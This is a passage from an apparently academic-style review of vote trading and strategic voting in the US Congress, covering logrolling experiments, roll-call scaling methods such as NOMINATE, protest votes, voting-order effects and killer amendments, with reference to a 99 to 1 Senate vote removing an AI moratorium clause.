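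Before each vote, students could offer a vote on one issue in exchange for a vote on another. The market stayed open for two or three minutes, with extra time after each trade. A computer then cast all the votes the way their holders preferred. With two issues, committees averaged 2.25 trades a round, and the theory predicted two. In the two versions with three issues, they averaged 3.0 and 2.5 trades, and the theory predicted three or four.

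The theory assumes that two members trade whenever both would gain if the vote took place immediately, and that trading stops when no such pair is left. Casella and Palfrey proved that trading between pairs always stops under these rules, although Riker and Brams had suspected that it might cycle. In the experiment, 76 per cent of rounds with two issues ended at such a stopping point, as did 64 per cent in each version with three. On average, students gained votes wherever the theory predicted they would buy and lost them wherever it predicted they would sell.

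The individual trades matched the theory much less well. Only 17 to 26 per cent gave both traders an immediate gain. Random trading would have produced 1 to 3 per cent, so students were clearly looking for gains. But in every version more than 40 per cent of trades changed nobody's payoff. Casella and Palfrey suggest that students were collecting votes on the issues they cared most about in case later trades made those votes matter.

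Such precautions can make a majority look stronger than it is. As members of the winning side acquire spare votes, the margin grows until no single trade can reverse the result. This helps explain why the most common outcome in all three versions was the one that would have occurred without any trading. The experiment cannot show how often members of Congress keep their promises, because traded votes changed hands at once and nobody could go back on a deal.

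### Looking for trades in Congress

Guerrero and Matter (2016) note in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* that both sides of a vote trade in Congress want to keep it secret. Casella and Palfrey add that committees write many deals into the text of a bill, so members have finished trading before the roll call. A yes vote that repays a favour also looks the same as one cast from conviction. Researchers therefore look for votes that a member's party, ideology and constituents do not explain, and then ask whether a trade would.

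If the same members unexpectedly support two different subsidies, they may have traded votes, or they may all favor subsidies. Stratmann (1992), in *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting*, built a statistical model that allows for both explanations and found signs of trading coalitions on some votes but not on others.

Farm policy is a natural place to look for vote trading because many crops have too few supporters in Congress to pass a programme alone. *Vote trading on farm legislation in the U.S. House* examined votes from 1985 and 1986 and found an active coalition among representatives of tobacco, sugar, peanut and dairy farmers and of the poor. Supporters of wheat, rice and cotton took much less part, and supporters of feed grains took none. Stratmann (1995), in *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress*, studied votes on farm, urban and labour subsidies. He concluded that trading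 was widespread, that many Democrats had changed their votes because of it and that their party helped arrange the deals.

Cohen and Malloy's *Friends in High Places* uses about 650,000 votes cast by 209 senators from 1989 to 2008 to test whether senators voted with colleagues who had attended the same university. It controls for how the rest of the senator's party and the other senator from the same state voted.

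To separate favours from shared opinions, Cohen and Malloy sorted bills by the industries they affected. A bill counted as irrelevant to a senator if no publicly traded company in those industries was based in the senator's state. A senator loses little by trading away a vote on such a bill, while a fellow graduate whose state has a lot at stake has reason to ask for it.

The results fit that explanation. When the share of interested fellow graduates voting yes rose by one standard deviation, a senator became about 5 percentage points more likely to vote yes, nearly 60 per cent of the effect of state-level considerations. Fellow graduates with no interest in the bill had no influence. On votes that were both close and irrelevant to the senator, the university connection mattered more than three times as much as on other votes.

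Cohen and Malloy's main example shows how hard it is to prove a particular trade. Zell Miller of Georgia was one of only six Democrats who voted for an energy and water spending bill for 2001. His state had little energy industry, and Georgia's other Democratic senator voted no. Miller had attended the University of Georgia, as had Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican whose state had a great deal at stake. But Miller often sided with Republicans and gave a keynote speech at their 2004 convention, so he may not have needed a favour to vote yes. Cohen and Malloy call their case "circumstantial", and they don't observe what senators received in return for their votes.

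A later study, *Logrolling in Congress*, tracked votes within bills over five Congresses and also found that former schoolmates tended to vote together, depending on how much the bill mattered to them. Vote trading did not seem to make members more effective at passing legislation, but it strongly predicted promotion to leadership.

In 1790 the first Congress agreed to have the federal government take over the states' war debts and to move the capital to the Potomac. Historians have long argued about whether this was a trade. Thomas Jefferson's account is that Alexander Hamilton and James Madison settled the exchange over dinner at his house. The House rejected the debt plan by 31 to 29 in April and approved it by 34 to 28 in July, after four members from Virginia and Maryland changed sides. We cannot tell from the roll calls whether the four were keeping a bargain, had won better terms for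 their states or had been persuaded.

Clinton and Meirowitz (2003) explain why ordinary estimates of members' positions cannot settle such a question. Every estimate assumes something about how members vote, and one that assumes sincere voting will treat the four as moderates on the debt question whether or not they traded. *Testing Explanations of Strategic Voting in Legislatures* (Clinton and Meirowitz 2004) proposes starting with a specific explanation of the 1790 votes, working out what it implies about the record and testing that. Likewise, a claim that senators traded on a modern vote is more useful if it predicts which senators should switch and on which other measure they should receive votes in return.

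### One clause inside a package

A vote on a package usually reveals very little about any one clause. Let c be the value a member places on the clause and r the value of everything else in the bill, both compared with the bill failing. The member votes yes if c + r is above zero, so a yes shows only that c is greater than −r. A member who values the rest of the bill at 10 could value the clause at −9 and still vote yes. The House vote for the budget package that first included the AI moratorium therefore probably reveals very little about members' views of the moratorium.

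The margin matters a little, because when leaders cannot spare a vote, any supporter who would oppose the bill over a clause can demand its removal. If the clause survives a narrow vote, probably no supporter hated it that much, or none had noticed it. When a package passes by 95 to 5, dozens of supporters could have objected without endangering it, so leaders had little reason to find out whether they did.

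A vote to strike the clause is better evidence because it separates c from r, but the tally still does not show how much each member cares. Each project in the universalism example would lose 99 to 1 on its own, yet all 100 senators would vote for the bill that contains them all.

Members of a successful logroll also have a reason to vote against striking one another's clauses, since removing one could end the whole bargain. By the time the Senate struck the AI clause by 99 to 1, no bargain was protecting it. Whether its supporters can revive it in another package depends on how strongly the 99 opposed it and on what the supporters can offer them.

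## Statistical estimates of preference from roll-call votes

A single roll call cannot show whether a member voted yes out of conviction, as part of a trade or to keep a promise to a leader. But members of Congress cast hundreds of recorded votes in every two-year Congress, and most follow a pattern. Scaling methods use all of these votes to estimate each member's ideal point. Researchers can then predict how members will vote or identify votes that don't fit the pattern. A forecaster might hope to learn from the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in the same way.

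### How scaling works

In the simple spatial model, a member always votes for the closer of two options. Real members are less predictable, so scaling methods add randomness. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe this approach in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*. A member with ideal point x gets a utility of −(x − y)² from a yes outcome at position y and −(x − n)² from a no outcome at position n. Each option's utility also includes a random amount representing everything the scale leaves out, such as a favour owed or a misunderstanding. The member votes yes if the yes total is higher.

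Subtracting one total from the other cancels the x² terms. If the difference between the two random amounts follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

P(yes) = Φ(βx − α), where β = 2(y − n)/σ and α = (y² − n²)/σ.

Φ turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2.33) is about 0.99.

Researchers call α the difficulty of the vote and β its discrimination. The names come from item response theory, which began in educational testing (Ramey 2026, *Measuring party loyalty*). Few students get a difficult exam question right, and a discriminating question separates strong students from weak ones. On a roll call, a higher α makes every member less likely to vote yes, and β controls how quickly the chance of a yes changes along the scale. If β is zero, a member's position makes no difference to the vote.

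Suppose a yes leads to a policy at 0.6, a no leaves policy at −0.2, and σ is 0.8. Then β is 2 and α is 0.4. A member at 0.2, the midpoint between the options, is equally likely to vote either way. A member at 0.7 votes yes with probability 0.84, and a member at −0.3 with probability 0.16. If σ were ten times as large, those two probabilities would be 0.54 and 0.46, and the vote would provide very little information about members' positions.

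Researchers see only the votes, so they must estimate x for every member and α and β for every roll call at the same time. *NOMINATE and American Political Development* (Everson, Valelly and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with three legislators and two votes. It slides the legislators and the options along a line until each legislator is close to the options he or she voted for. For a real Congress, a computer searches for the values that make the recorded votes most probable.

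The resulting scale has no natural units or direction. Doubling every ideal point and halving every β would not change any prediction, and neither would reversing all their signs. Researchers therefore usually fix the average ideal point at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, and use party to decide which end is conservative. An ideal point shows where a member stands relative to colleagues, but not which AI law the member would accept.

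### NOMINATE and Bayesian models

The best-known scaling method is NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. A later version, DW-NOMINATE, produces the scores on the website Voteview, according to Voteview's *About the project*. In one dimension, and leaving out a weighting constant, its formula is

P(yes) = Φ(b[exp(−d²/2) − exp(−e²/2)]),

where d is the member's distance from the yes outcome, e is the distance from the no outcome and b is the same for every vote. The exponentials give utility the shape of a bell curve, which flattens out far from the ideal point. A member who is a long way from both options is therefore close to indifferent between them.

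Under the squared-distance formula, by contrast, members farther from both options prefer the nearer one more strongly. If the options are at 0.5 and 1, a member at 0 prefers the nearer one by 0.75, and a member at −1 prefers it by 1.75. In NOMINATE the gaps are 0.28 and 0.19 before multiplying by b, so the extreme member has the weaker preference. An extremist's vote with the other side is therefore a little easier to explain with NOMINATE.

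In 2004 Clinton, Jackman and Rivers combined the squared-distance formula with Bayesian statistics. Their method, often called IDEAL, starts with a rough assumption about how the ideal points, difficulties and discriminations are distributed, and updates it with the votes. It produces a range of plausible positions for each member instead of a single number. *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (Luque and Sosa, 2022) describes extensions that let ideal points drift over time or treat abstentions as informative. Everson and colleagues report that the argument over whether to use NOMINATE has died down because its scores correlate closely with those of its rivals.

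Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Common Space DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*, fitted NOMINATE to about 17 million votes that 11,976 members of Congress cast between 1789 and 2014. The model classified 87.2 per cent of the votes correctly. Lopsided votes inflate this kind of figure, since guessing that all 100 senators will vote yes is right for 99 of them on a 99 to 1 vote. Carroll and colleagues therefore also compared the model's errors with those from always guessing the majority. The model made 62 per cent fewer errors, which implies that always guessing the majority would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

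Two scales are enough to achieve this fit, and usually one is. Some scholars find that implausible because Congress deals with so many subjects, and a model that fits well on average can still fit some votes poorly. AI preemption may divide each party internally in a way that has little to do with left and right. If so, β for a vote on it would be close to zero on the main scale, and a senator's general score would do little to predict their vote.

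### What a lopsided vote adds

The probit formula also shows how much one vote can reveal about one member. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which is higher when a vote locates the member more precisely. Write z for βx − α, p for Φ(z), and φ(z) for the height of the normal bell curve at z. After a yes, the logarithm of the vote's probability changes with x at the rate βφ(z)/p. After a no, it changes at the rate −βφ(z)/(1 − p). Squaring each rate, weighting it by the chance of that vote and adding the two gives

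I = β²φ(z)²/[p(1 − p)].

| Chance that the member votes yes | Information from the vote | Votes needed to locate the member with a standard error of 0.1, if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.64β² | 39 |
| 0.70 | 0.58β² | 43 |
| 0.90 | 0.34β² | 73 |
| 0.95 | 0.22β² | 112 |
| 0.99 | 0.07β² | 348 |

A vote that the member was 99 per cent likely to support carries about a ninth as much information as an evenly balanced one. This figure assumes that α and β are already known. In practice lopsided votes are even less informative, because it is hard to estimate β well from a handful of dissenters.

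Nearly all the information comes from the dissenters. At p = 0.99, a no pulls on the estimate of x with a strength of about 2.7β, roughly a hundred times the 0.027β of a yes. A lone no can therefore shift a member's estimate a long way, even though votes with the majority hardly change it.

A 99 to 1 tally also fits two very different explanations. In the first, β is high and the midpoint is so far towards one end of the scale that only the most extreme member lies beyond it. In the second, β is zero and α is −2.33, so every senator had the same 1 per cent chance of voting no, whatever their position on the scale. The two explanations imply different things about who would change sides next on a milder bill, and one dissenter is not enough to choose between them.

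NOMINATE discards near-unanimous votes. According to Everson and colleagues, it leaves out any roll call where the losing side has less than 2.5 per cent of the vote. With 100 senators voting, it would use a 97 to 3 vote but not a 98 to 2 vote. The AI vote had a minority of 1 per cent, so under this rule Voteview's scores leave it out. Carroll and colleagues counted 49,276 roll calls in the Senate and 53,530 in the House up to 2014. The rule excluded 8 per cent of the Senate votes and 12 per cent of the House votes.

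Their data files still list the excluded votes, with zeros in the fields that give a vote's position on the scale. Users could easily misread those zeros as meaning that the vote split the chamber down the middle.

A forecaster who predicts the next preemption vote from these scores therefore learns nothing from the 99 to 1 vote. Ignoring that vote is reasonable for ranking the senators, but the vote does show something NOMINATE cannot represent, which is that almost every senator was willing, for whatever reason, to vote to remove the clause in that form.

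### Measuring preferences from lopsided votes alone

James Snyder and Tim Groseclose, who had modeled the buying of supermajorities, used lopsided votes very differently in 2000, to estimate legislators' preferences. They assumed that party leaders save their efforts for votes they might lose. If so, members can follow their own preferences when the result isn't in doubt, and lopsided votes are the cleanest evidence of those preferences.

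In Ramey's notation, their model is

P(yes) = Φ(βx − α + ρδ),

where δ is the push from the party and ρ is 1 if leaders care about the vote and 0 if they don't. Snyder and Groseclose set ρ to 0 whenever more than 65 per cent of the chamber was on one side. They estimated ideal points from these votes only. Then they took each close vote and tested whether knowing a member's party helped to predict the vote once they had allowed for the member's ideal point. If it did, they counted that as party influence.

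McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001), in *Monte Carlo Analysis of the Snyder-Groseclose Approach*, repeated the analysis for five Houses between 1957 and 1998, and their results appeared to match the originals. Party had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction on 45.0 per cent of the 1,516 close votes, but on only 5.7 per cent of the lopsided ones. This looks like strong evidence that leaders press their members only when the outcome is in doubt.

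McCarty and colleagues argued that the Snyder-Groseclose method would find this pattern even if leaders never pressed anyone. They simulated a House of 218 Democrats and 217 Republicans whose votes depended only on their ideal points and chance. A sound test should have found party influence on about 1 per cent of the close votes. The method found it on 0.6 to 73.1 per cent, depending on the simulation's settings. It did worst when the parties barely overlapped and chance played a small part, conditions that McCarty and colleagues consider likely in recent Congresses.

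The main problem with lopsided votes is that they give poor estimates for members in the middle of the scale. Their midpoints lie towards the ends, so they separate extremists from everyone else but reveal little about the order of the members in between. In the worst case, the estimated and true positions of the middle sixth of the House correlated at 0.66 when the estimates used only lopsided votes, compared with 0.97 when they used all votes. A member's party then carries information about ideology that the estimates lack, and the test wrongly counts its effect as party pressure.

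The test can fail even if researchers know every ideal point exactly. Suppose members are spread evenly between −1 and 1, all Democrats are to the left of all Republicans, and everyone votes sincerely and without error. For a vote with its midpoint at c, the estimated party effect is −1 + 4|c| − 3c², although the true effect is zero. A 50–50 vote along party lines gives −1, the largest possible effect. A 67–33 vote gives roughly zero, and a 75–25 vote gives +0.25, as if leaders were pushing their members towards the other party. If votes include a realistic amount of random error, the bias for a 50–50 split shrinks to about −0.04, which would wrongly suggest that party pressure had switched the votes of 2 per cent of members.

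When McCarty and colleagues estimated ideal points from all the votes, the share of close votes with a significant party effect fell from 45.0 to 8.8 per cent. For the House of 1997–98, it fell from 76.7 per cent to zero. These estimates probably err in the other direction, understating party influence. If leaders press their members on close votes year after year, the pressure becomes part of the estimated ideal points and the test can no longer detect it. Snyder and Groseclose also published their own simulations, but McCarty and colleagues objected that these assumed away one of the sources of error.

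Ramey raises a deeper objection, that researchers have "no way of knowing" whether parties care about close votes and not about lopsided ones. Sorting votes by their final margin is especially risky, because pressure affects the margin. If leaders persuade thirty reluctant members, the vote may end up among the lopsided ones that are supposed to be free of pressure. In Snyder and Groseclose's own model of vote buying, leaders deliberately buy more votes than they need.

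On a close vote, α and δ appear only as the difference δ − α, so researchers can estimate that difference but not the push from each party separately. Ramey also describes an iterated version by William Minozzi and Craig Volden, which begins with the same division into close and lopsided votes. It moves close votes with no significant party effect into the pressure-free group, estimates everything again, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. This corrects some mistakes about close votes, but it still starts by treating lopsided votes as pressure-free.

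Ramey uses party leaders' speeches on the House floor to identify the votes that leaders care about. Between 1989 and 2014, Republican leaders spoke for or against a measure on about 4.7 per cent of roll calls and Democratic leaders on 5.9 per cent. Ramey accepts that this method may miss votes where leaders applied pressure in private, but the usual measures of loyalty also miss a good deal. Of the 25 Republicans who voted against John Boehner as Speaker in January 2015, 23 had party-unity scores at least as high as those of the members who supported him.

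If Snyder and Groseclose are right that party leaders press members mainly on close votes, the 99 senators who voted to strike the AI clause were probably under little pressure from their parties by the time of the roll call. Governors and campaign groups could still press them, since that pressure doesn't depend on the margin. If the next vote on preemption is close, party leaders will have a reason to press them too.

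### Votes that mislead the models

Members also cast insincere votes against the majority, and a few of these can badly distort the results because scaling gives dissent so much weight. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who entered the House in 2019, supports the Green New Deal and abolishing the immigration agency ICE. Yet NOMINATE ranked her only the 29th most liberal of 56 new Democrats. Jeffrey Lewis, who has helped refine NOMINATE, explained why on Voteview.

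On one spending bill, Ocasio-Cortez was the only Democrat to vote no, alongside all but about ten Republicans. NOMINATE gave her vote a probability of less than 2 per cent even at the moderate position it had assigned her. Observers of Congress recognise such votes as protests, but the model does not account for protests, so it fits the vote best by moving her estimated position to the right. The many votes on which she agreed with other liberals do little to move her back, because a moderate Democrat would have voted the same way. The distortion is smaller when a large group of liberals joins the Republicans against the moderates, because the vote then appears to have little to do with left and right and has little effect on the estimates.

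A vote on an emergency spending bill for the border crisis had a similar effect on three of Ocasio-Cortez's colleagues. Lewis's *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* identifies it as the most important vote in explaining the four's estimates. They were the only Democrats to vote no, along with all but three Republicans. Rashida Tlaib and Ilhan Omar had been among the three highest-profile liberals at the top of the ranking of new Democrats. Tlaib later ranked 34th and Omar 33rd.

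Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, added protest to a standard item-response model of the House from 1889 to 2022. They allowed for it only when a member belonged to the majority party and at least 90 per cent of that party voted yes. In those cases

P(yes) = (1 − r)F and P(no) = r + (1 − r)(1 − F),

where F is the usual probability of a yes and r is the member's own tendency to protest. The 90 per cent applies to the majority party, not the whole House, so many of these votes were close overall.

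Suppose r is 0.05. If a member votes no when their ideal point implies a 98 per cent chance of voting yes, the chance that the vote was a protest is roughly 70 per cent. If the implied chance was only 60 per cent, the chance of a protest is about 10 per cent. The model gives less weight to votes that are more likely to be protests, then estimates the ideal points again. Jared Golden of Maine was the only Democrat to oppose a bill on background checks for gun buyers, and the model treats that vote as conservative because his other votes are also conservative.

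Protest votes were rare. They were possible on 27.4 per cent of bills, and about three members, or just over 1 per cent of the majority party, cast one on each of those bills. Fewer than one in 500 of all votes were protests. Harris Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where Fowler teaches, gives a rougher figure of 1 to 3 per cent in its summary of the research. Fowler and Lewis estimate that protest votes changed the outcome only twice, which fits with members using them to make a point when the bill will pass anyway.

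The effect on a few members was still large. In the House of 2021–22, the standard model ranked the six members of the Squad, a group of progressive Democrats, between 56th and 187th most liberal. The adjusted model ranked them among the seven most liberal. In the House of 1903–04, Edward Vreeland, a New York Republican, went from 95th most conservative to 2nd. Most other members barely moved in either House.

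The adjusted scores were closer than the standard model's to estimates of ideology based on campaign donations in 20 of 21 Congresses. Because those estimates don't use votes, this is a better test than matching the Squad's reputation, which Fowler and Lewis built the model partly to explain. Changing the 90 per cent threshold to anything between 70 and 95 per cent made no substantial difference, and adding further dimensions of ideology to the standard model did not reproduce the results.

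Seo and colleagues drop the restriction to one party. Their formula is P(yes) = Φ(βx − α + γ), with a separate shift γ for every member on every vote. Without limits, these shifts could explain any record perfectly, so Seo and colleagues assume that most are zero and penalize each nonzero shift by the same amount, regardless of its size. This is the ℓ0 penalty in their title. A vote gets a shift only if it is far enough from what the member's ideal point predicts, and a vote with a shift no longer distorts the ideal point. The more familiar ℓ1 penalty grows with the size of the shift, so it shrinks large shifts and leaves some of the distortion in place.

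To test the method, Seo and colleagues simulated a House of 395 members and 1,455 votes, then reversed up to 80 votes each for four extreme Democrats. With 80 reversals, the standard model and the ℓ1 version misplaced these members by more than 0.6, while the ℓ0 version's errors stayed within 0.2. They reversed votes with the highest discrimination, where a false vote distorts the estimates most and is easiest to detect, so subtler insincere voting would probably be harder to detect.

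On real votes from 2019–20, the method moved Ocasio-Cortez's estimated position from 0.475 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 (the most liberal position in the House) to 1 (the most conservative). It moved Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who often breaks with his party, from 0.755 to 0.989. The method identifies votes that don't fit, but it cannot show why a member cast them. A sincere vote on an issue that doesn't follow the usual liberal-conservative divide could look the same as a protest vote.

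Legislators who cast protest votes may also consider how close the vote will be. In May 2021 a bill to fund security at the Capitol passed the House by 213 to 212. Three members of the Squad voted no and the other three voted "present". If one of those voting "present" had voted no, the bill would have failed on a tie. This is the result one would expect if the six wanted to object without defeating the bill, although the roll call alone cannot prove that they coordinated.

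These corrections address dissenting votes and help little with members who join a near-unanimous majority against their own views. If researchers included the 99 to 1 vote, either model would give almost every senator a very high chance of voting yes on it. None of the 99 yes votes, including Cruz's, would then look out of place, and the method could flag only the single no.

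## Natural experiments and comparisons between kinds of vote

Several researchers have compared situations that give the same members different reasons to vote strategically, instead of scaling votes. If a senator votes differently depending on when the clerk calls their name, or on whether a bill can become law, then something besides the senator's opinion of the bill is affecting the vote.

### Voting in alphabetical order

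The Senate clerk calls members' names in alphabetical order. Senators who arrive late can usually vote until about fifteen minutes after the roll call begins, but only those near the front of the alphabet can commit themselves before everyone else.

Voting early helps a senator who would rather vote against their party's bill but doesn't want it to fail. Suppose the party needs two more yes votes and three of its members have yet to vote. Each loses 1 by voting yes, because constituents dislike the bill, and gains 2 if it passes. If the first votes no, the other two will both vote yes to pass the bill, so they get 1 each and the first gets 2. Senators who don't think ahead would miss this opportunity, so their place in the order should not affect how they vote.

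Spenkuch (2014), in *Backward Induction in the Wild*, tested this on 39,929 Senate roll calls from 1857 to 2013, which contain about three million votes. A senator's place in the voting order changes when colleagues retire, lose their seats or miss a vote, so he could compare the same senator's record at different places. He counted a vote as a defection if it differed from the vote of most of the senator's party colleagues, and 18.5 per cent of votes did.

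| Votes | Change in the chance of defecting, from first in the order to last | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, all | −16.6 points | 5.4 |
| Senate, close | −29.8 points | 8.8 |
| Senate, lopsided | −5.7 points | 3.8 |
| House, all | −4.2 points | 7.7 |

The estimates for lopsided Senate votes and for the House are too small to distinguish from zero. Spenkuch defined lopsided votes using Snyder and Groseclose's threshold of 65 per cent, which is well below 90 per cent. The practical effect is modest because hardly any senator moves from one end of the alphabet to the other. A senator who moved back ten places in a chamber of 100 would be about 1.7 percentage points less likely to defect.

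Senators also seemed to learn the tactic slowly. Those who had cast fewer than 1,000 votes, roughly four years of voting at the historical average, showed no sign of using it. Experienced senators responded to how opponents a few places behind them were likely to vote, but not to opponents much further down the list.

Spenkuch found that the majority party won narrowly more than twice as often as it lost narrowly, the same pattern that King and Zeckhauser attributed to leaders' vote options. In his model, reluctant senators near the end of the roll call supply the votes the majority still needs, without having promised them to anyone. The order effect also appears on votes that the majority lost by fewer than five, so these senators must sometimes miscalculate.

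The published version, *Backward Induction in the Wild* (Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby, 2018), also found that senators early in the voting order vote with their party less often, and concluded that they free ride on later colleagues. It rejected vote buying and learning from earlier votes as explanations. The American Economic Association's summary of the article, *Rejecting the party line* (2018), notes that the first and last senators behaved much alike when a bill was set to pass easily.

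Zelizer (2025), in *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere and found no detectable effect of voting order in the Senates of 2013 to 2023, in the House, in three state legislatures or in a more sensitive test of the Senate based on state delegations. He also repeated the original analysis and found several limitations that raise doubts about it. He then compared voters' opinions with senators' votes on some of the most prominent bills of the past two decades, and found no case in which a senator cast a pivotal vote against constituents' views.

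The House result doesn't settle the dispute. Spenkuch also found no effect there and treated this as support for his theory, because representatives have voted electronically, in no fixed order, since 1973. The result for recent Senates counts more against his theory. In his data the effect was weakest in the 1960s and 1970s, when party pressure was low, so the theory predicts a strong effect in today's partisan Senate. Ten years include few changes in the alphabetical order, so a modest effect could go undetected, but the more sensitive test found nothing either.

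Some of the original estimates are also hard to believe. One, based only on senators who died or left suddenly mid-Congress, was 52 points. The average defection rate was 18.5 per cent, so a steady decline that steep would put the last senator's rate below zero. The standard error was 26 points, so the real effect could be far smaller. The evidence now leans against a large effect.

The dispute matters less for lopsided votes, where neither side finds that voting order has an effect. For a 99 to 1 vote, Spenkuch's model and position-taking both imply that the votes record the positions senators wanted to take.

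### Votes that can change the law

A senator's place in the alphabet changes the incentives only slightly, but whether a bill can become law should matter much more. Gray and Jenkins divided the roll calls of the Obama years on that basis. They used only facts known before each vote, so that a bill's outcome could not affect how they classified it.

Gray and Jenkins always counted spending bills, debt limit increases and emergency measures as credible, because Congress has to pass them whichever party is in control. They also counted final votes on the reports of conference committees, which reconcile the two chambers' versions of a bill. For most other bills, they looked at the vote in the first chamber. While Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate, a bill that had passed the House counted as credible in the Senate only if at least 20 members of the House minority had voted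 for it. In 2015 and 2016, when a Republican Congress faced a Democratic president, a bill needed at least 290 votes in the House or 67 in the Senate, enough to override a veto.

These rules produced 426 credible votes in the House and 156 in the Senate. Ideal points from the credible votes closely matched those from the other votes, with a correlation of 0.97 in the House and 0.96 in the Senate. Almost all the House Republicans whose scores clearly differed looked more moderate on the credible votes.

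Senate Republicans were the only group whose spread changed noticeably. The standard deviation of their ideal points was 0.47 on credible votes and 0.31 on all votes. On credible votes, Susan Collins of Maine was indistinguishable from Ben Nelson, a moderate Democrat from Nebraska, and far from Mike Lee of Utah, one of the most conservative Republicans.

Gray and Jenkins suggest that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, caused this by openly pursuing a strategy of obstruction. Moderates could join the rest of the party in opposing a bill that would not become law, but when a compromise could become law, they were more willing to support it and the most conservative members were less willing. The explanation is plausible, although Gray and Jenkins did not test it separately. It is also a reason for caution about the AI clause, which Republicans wrote, since their senators may again look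 more united on a vote with little at stake than on one that decides the law.

Gray and Jenkins repeated the exercise for the Eisenhower years, 1953 to 1961, to check that the result was not limited to a polarised era. Both parties were far more divided internally in those years. They classed 393 of 621 passage votes as credible. The two sets of scores were again similar, though the differences were somewhat larger in the House, where moderates looked more extreme on the full record than on credible votes.

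Ideal points mostly record members' order, so they can stay the same while a near-unanimous margin collapses. Suppose 100 senators are ranked from least to most favourable to a bill. When the bill is only symbolic, everyone from the sixth senator upwards votes for it, and it passes 95 to 5. When it can become law, governors and companies fight it harder, and only senators from the forty-sixth upwards vote for it. The ranking is the same, but the tally is now 55 to 45, which is not enough to end a filibuster.

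In the scaling formula, higher stakes change α, the difficulty of the vote, but not the members' ideal points. Researchers estimate a separate α for each roll call, so the correlation between two sets of ideal points cannot show how much α would change when the stakes rise. The correlation is also very weak evidence about near-unanimous votes, because those votes barely affect ideal points. Gray and Jenkins counted no House vote under suspension of the rules as credible, so their credible votes leave out much of the chamber's uncontroversial lawmaking.

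Gray and Jenkins read their results as support for Mayhew's account of position-taking. But members who care only about policy could produce the same results if they voted for the bills they liked whether or not those bills had a chance of passing. Gray and Jenkins accept that several closely related motives could explain the scores, and suggest that ideal points may measure members' preferences among the positions available to them rather than among policies.

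### Procedural votes and votes on passage

The difference between procedure and substance is clearer in the House. In *The Two Faces of Congressional Roll-Call Voting* (2014), Jessee and Theriault examined every House roll call from 1973 to 2008 and found that the influences on members' procedural votes had become increasingly different from those on their final-passage votes, especially in the most recent Congresses studied.

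Their earlier paper, *Party and Constituency Influence on Procedural and Final Passage Voting*, found that party became more important relative to constituency between 1993 and 2008, most of all on procedural votes. They concluded that this could account for much of the increase in polarisation in that period. Sean Theriault had made a related argument in his 2008 book *Party Polarization in Congress*, that including procedural votes exaggerates how far apart the parties are on policy.

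This result is compatible with Gray and Jenkins's finding that the kind of vote made little difference, because the studies measured different things. Jessee and Theriault asked how much party and constituency influenced members' votes, while Gray and Jenkins asked whether members kept the same places on a scale. If leaders persuade every member of a party to vote together on procedure, party influence rises sharply, but the most conservative Republican may still be the most conservative. Gray and Jenkins also grouped procedural votes with amendments and symbolic bills, which would dilute any effect specific to procedure.

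The mix of recorded votes has changed too. Until the early 1970s the House took no recorded votes on amendments in the Committee of the Whole, the form in which it usually debates them. Once the rules made it easier to demand a recorded vote, the number of roll calls on amendments rose sharply, peaking in 1977 and 1978. From the 1980s the majority's leaders increasingly limited the amendments members could offer. In a 2003 article on the House from 1971 to 2000, Jason Roberts and Steven Smith therefore separated votes on amendments from other votes. Otherwise, party voting can appear to rise or fall simply because the House is recording votes on different questions.

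These findings come from the House, but they suggest that the 99 senators who voted to strike the AI clause might not all oppose every bill that contains preemption. A senator who did so could still vote with the party on a motion to take up a larger bill with a similar clause. Most constituents would find that vote harder to follow than a vote on the clause itself.

### Amendments meant to kill a bill

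A killer amendment turns a bill that would have passed into one that fails. Members who support the bill can prevent this by voting strategically, so killer amendments are a good test of how often members do so. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, explain how a killer amendment works using an example with three legislators.

| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
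|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| 2 | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| 3 | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

The original bill would pass 2 to 1, with only legislator 3 opposed. So legislator 3 proposes the amendment, and legislator 2, who likes it, helps pass it. Legislators 1 and 3 then defeat the amended bill, which leaves legislator 2 with the worst possible outcome. Legislator 2 could have avoided this by voting against the amendment and then for the original bill.

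If members know one another's preferences and think ahead, killer amendments should never work. When one does work, it suggests that some members would rather be seen supporting the amendment than save the bill, because a strategic vote is hard to explain to constituents, as Denzau and colleagues argued.

The best-known possible example of an amendment that killed a bill is the Powell amendment of 1956, on segregated schools. The political scientist William Riker argued that most of the House supported the school bill without the amendment. The House never voted on the unamended bill, so the roll calls cannot prove this. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers in 1990, and later John Gilmour and Gerry Mackie, doubted that most southern Democrats had supported the bill even before the amendment. If they hadn't, the bill was going to fail anyway, and northern Democrats lost nothing by voting for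 the amendment.

In 2003 Evans and colleagues found party whips' counts from before the vote. The whips had listed many southern Democrats as supporting the unamended bill or leaning towards it, enough for it to pass easily. These counts are better evidence than the roll calls because they cover the unamended bill, which the House never voted on. A member listed as "leaning yes" can still vote no, but Finocchiaro and Jenkins conclude that the counts appear to vindicate Riker.

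Wider searches have found very few killer amendments. *"Killer" Amendments in Congress* (Wilkerson 1999) studied 76 amendments that members of Congress had described as killers between 1993 and 1996. Wilkerson traced what happened to each bill and compared the votes with what members' NOMINATE scores predicted. He could not attribute any bill's defeat to one of these amendments, and found that identifiable strategic voting was extremely rare.

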